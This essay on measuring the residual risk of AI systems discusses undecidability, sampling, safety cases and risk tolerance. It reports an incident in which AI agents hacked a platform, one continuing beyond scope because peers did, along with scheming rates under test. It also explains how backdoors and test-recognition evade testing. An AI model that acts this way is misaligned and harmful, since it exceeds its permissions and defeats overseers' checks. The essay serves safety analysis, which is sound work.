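Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying the safety of highly capable systems is computationally infeasible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that statistical testing and other limited checks don't avoid this problem. Neither goes as far as calling measurement worthless, but readers could easily conclude that it is.

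The opening claim rests on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain why this applies to alignment:

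1. Suppose there is a verifier that always judges correctly whether a model is aligned.
2. Somebody writes a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code.
3. If the verdict is "aligned", the model gives a bad output. If it is "misaligned", the model behaves well.
4. The verdict is wrong in both cases, so no such verifier can exist.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, including some that never stop. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. Its inputs also have a limited size, so one could decide whether it is safe by trying them all. The question is therefore decidable but intractable, meaning that the answer would take far too long to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even checking 2⁸⁰ cases, which Melo and colleagues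 call tractable, would take 38 million years at a billion checks a second.

An agent that runs in a loop may never stop, so the undecidability returns unless the developer limits the number of steps. Melo and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. Their example is a model with a judge that replaces every bad output with a harmless one, though they acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part.

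Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one finite system isn't enough for an AI that rewrites itself. The guarantee would have to hold for every finite configuration the AI might turn into, and by Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem no algorithm can certify that in general. But Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed finite system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case. A released model whose parameters don't change is such a system. If its parameters do change, the old test results no longer apply automatically, but the same is true after any retraining.

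None of this shows that a particular model is unsafe. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, a system can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists within a given formal framework. The failure probability may be zero even if nobody can prove it. For a language model with a softmax and plain sampling, however, it is easy to show that the probability is above zero, because the model can produce any text. The developer doesn't know how high the probability is, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent them from estimating it.

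Sampling can estimate the failure rate without testing every case. Three million trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on that rate at one in a million, whether there are a thousand possible prompts or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, because the bound depends only on the number of trials. Similarly, a random sample of 1,000 voters is about as accurate for a large country as for a city. The result has 95% confidence rather than the certainty of a proof, and it applies only to the kind of prompts that the evaluators sampled. Within those limits it is evidence, so the argument that a finite number of cases can provide no evidence is wrong.

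Yao offers five impossibility results, which the paper calls pillars. According to one, the set of safe policies has measure zero, so a policy picked at random would almost surely be unsafe. But training doesn't pick policies at random, and a non-random process can land in a set of measure zero, as a compass does when it traces a circle in the plane.

Another part of the argument is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even with some tolerance for error. For problems of this kind, a single failing input quickly proves that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows an equally quick proof of safety that works in every case. Yao also assumes that a system counts as safe only if somebody has proved that no input leads to catastrophic harm. No sample can meet that standard, however low the failure rate, so the assumption rules out measurement without needing any theorem.

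Yao's own definitions leave room for measuring residual risk. Yao defines the alignment error ε as the measure of the set of inputs on which a policy acts unsafely. If that measure is a probability distribution over prompts, ε is an average failure probability, which evaluators can estimate by sampling. Elsewhere ε is a distance, and a policy is safe only if no input change smaller than ε leads to a catastrophe. This second condition covers every possible input, so a proof that the condition is hard to check doesn't show that the average is hard to estimate. Yao ends with three options: limit what AI systems can do, invent new approaches to safety, or accept a risk that nobody can eliminate. Measurement matters for the last option because anyone considering it will want to know how large the risk is.

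### Hidden triggers

Passing tests can be almost no evidence that a model is safe if someone has tampered with it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can use the cryptography behind digital signatures to add a backdoor to a classifier. The trainer can then use a secret key to create inputs that trigger the unwanted behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can detect the backdoor by testing the model. For certain learning methods, even full access to the parameters and training data doesn't reveal it.

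If setting off the trigger by luck is as hard as guessing a 128-bit code, a random prompt does so with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and every test that anyone could run will find no failures. That result is accurate for ordinary prompts, but anyone who has the key can cause a failure every time, as in an extreme version of model B.

Undecidability doesn't prevent sampling from measuring residual risk, because it doesn't affect which prompts users send. Sampling fails to measure the risk from a hidden trigger, however, because somebody can send prompts that the test distribution almost never contains. The trigger need not be cryptographic. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the trigger is the absence of a recognisable test, which is present in all real use.

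Whether a defender can learn to recognise a model's triggers can depend on how they got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn to recognise the triggers too. If the rule for identifying triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

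Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the rule meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This is little help before release, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and may have none until somebody uses it. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the parameters or the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* uses such tampering to hide triggers from people with complete access. Developers who worry about these attacks need evidence about the training process, such as who had access to it and where the data came from, which more clean answers won't provide.

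### No probability of catastrophe is acceptable

1. Some failures of AI systems would be catastrophic.
2. For catastrophic harm, no probability above zero is acceptable.
3. Every language model has a probability above zero of such a failure.
4. Every language model is therefore unacceptable, and measuring the probability is beside the point.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of categorically intolerable risks to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls extinction from AI a "live possibility" and wants AI development to stop until someone solves the alignment problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe the arithmetic that leads to zero tolerance. A risk assessment combines the probability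 of harm with its severity. An existential catastrophe would appear to be infinitely severe, so even a negligible probability of one gives an infinite risk.

Neither the treaties nor the call for a halt depends on zero tolerance for risk. The treaties ban conduct, such as making a weapon, and don't require governments to prove that the probability of an attack is zero. A similar rule for AI might forbid the release of any model that substantially helps beginners make a pathogen, but someone would have to test whether a model gives that much help. Calling extinction a live possibility is also a claim about how probable it is. Someone who puts the probability at 10% can demand a halt and still accept a risk of one in a trillion.

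Treating a catastrophe as infinitely severe also makes it impossible to rank releasing a model against withholding it by expected harm. Withholding the model may itself leave some chance of catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped to contain a pandemic. Both choices then have infinite expected harm.

With finite numbers, a developer can compare the expected harm from different risks. Suppose a service answers 365 billion queries a year, one answer in 100 million contains a dangerous medical error, and one such error in 100 is fatal. That makes 3,650 errors and 36.5 expected deaths a year. Suppose the same model might also help somebody carry out an attack that kills a million people. If the probability of that is 10⁻⁸ a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, and the medical errors are the more urgent problem. If it is 10⁻⁴ a year, the expected number is 100, and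 the attack is more urgent. A developer who rejects both probabilities just because they are above zero has no way to choose which problem to fix first.

Most people want more caution about large disasters than expected deaths alone would justify. Risk analysts express this with a curve, which Yao gives as

F · N^α ≤ k

where F is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill N people, k is a constant, and α is larger the more a society dreads big accidents. Suppose a society accepts a risk of one in 10,000 a year for an accident with 100 deaths. The limits for larger accidents are then:

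| Deaths | Highest acceptable yearly probability, α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² |

Yao proves that the tolerable error shrinks to zero as capability and the damage it makes possible grow without limit. But an actual system has finite capability, so its tolerable error is above zero, like every entry in this table.

A weaker version of the argument holds up. If a single bad answer can cause a catastrophe, a limit of 10⁻⁸ a year spread over 365 billion queries allows a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per query. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 10²⁰ trials without a failure, or 300 million years at a billion trials a day. Sampling can therefore show that a catastrophic risk is too high, but not that it is low enough.

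Engineers estimate accident probabilities too low to measure directly by breaking an accident into steps and estimating the probability of each one, as the US Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear plants in 1975. For an AI-assisted attack, the steps might be that the model gives a harmful answer, the filter misses it, the user can act on it, and the attack succeeds. Evaluators can measure the first two directly. Jackson and colleagues warn that the method assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI.

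### Copies that fail together

Expected harm also depends on whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and at each hospital it has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, two or more hospitals are affected on the same day about once every seven months, and neighbouring hospitals can help. If all the copies fail on the same days, every hospital loses its system at once about once every 27 years. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases, but simultaneous failures could do far more harm.

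Copies of a model have the same parameters, so whatever makes one fail may well make the others fail too. By contrast, two nuclear plants of the same design at least differ in staff and wear. Agents can also influence one another. Großmann cites the evaluator METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its peers were doing it. A test that runs one agent at a time can't measure this influence.

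The same problem affects safeguards. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten techniques fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, the probability is 10%, and the other nine add nothing. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven possible causes of failure and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these causes, although the overlap varies. They infer that a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as the rest.

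### Tolerable risk and safety cases

Industries that can't eliminate a danger decide how much of it to tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the limits for nuclear power in Britain, where a risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

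Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and makes an accident that would kill 1,000 people ten times less likely. If the accident had a yearly probability of one in 1,000, the safeguard prevents 0.9 expected deaths a year at about $11 million each, and the operator may well have to pay for it. If the probability was one in 100,000, the cost is about $1.1 billion per death prevented, which looks grossly disproportionate. The operator therefore can't apply ALARP without some estimate of the probability. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, but it does so only if someone puts a finite value on the harm, because no cost would be disproportionate if the harm were infinite.

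Developers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. As Feakins and colleagues describe it, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it less likely or less severe, and document what they did. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

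Feakins and colleagues give the example of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk.

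A tenfold reduction doesn't by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. The percentages come from test scenarios, so the risk in use also depends, as with cheating, on how often a model has the opportunity to misbehave. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on how much harm each case causes and who is chosen as the risk owner. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers should decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but in their example the developer accepts the risk, while much of the harm would fall on other people.

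They also criticise existing AI safety cases for relying too much on tests just before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. A measured failure rate is one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside the choice of training data, the safeguards around the model and monitoring after release.

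### What regulators and developers count as acceptable

Official rules for AI are much less specific than those for nuclear plants. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code doesn't define these methods, and experts don't agree on what they are. Two developers could therefore follow the code and reach very different figures for the same risk.

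Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of frontier AI mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of limits on probability. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as help a beginner build a weapon. A model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not specify how often those safeguards may fail.

xAI goes further than most companies in putting a number on the harm. Its framework calls for heightened safeguards when users' prompts pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence, with a particular focus on attacks that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives xAI 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance because xAI never specifies what probability counts as non-trivial. If the threshold is one in 1,000 a year, xAI could tolerate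 nearly 0.1 expected deaths a year from an attack that kills 100 people. If it is one in a billion, that figure is a million times lower. A model with a measured probability of one in a million a year would need heightened safeguards under the second threshold but not the first.
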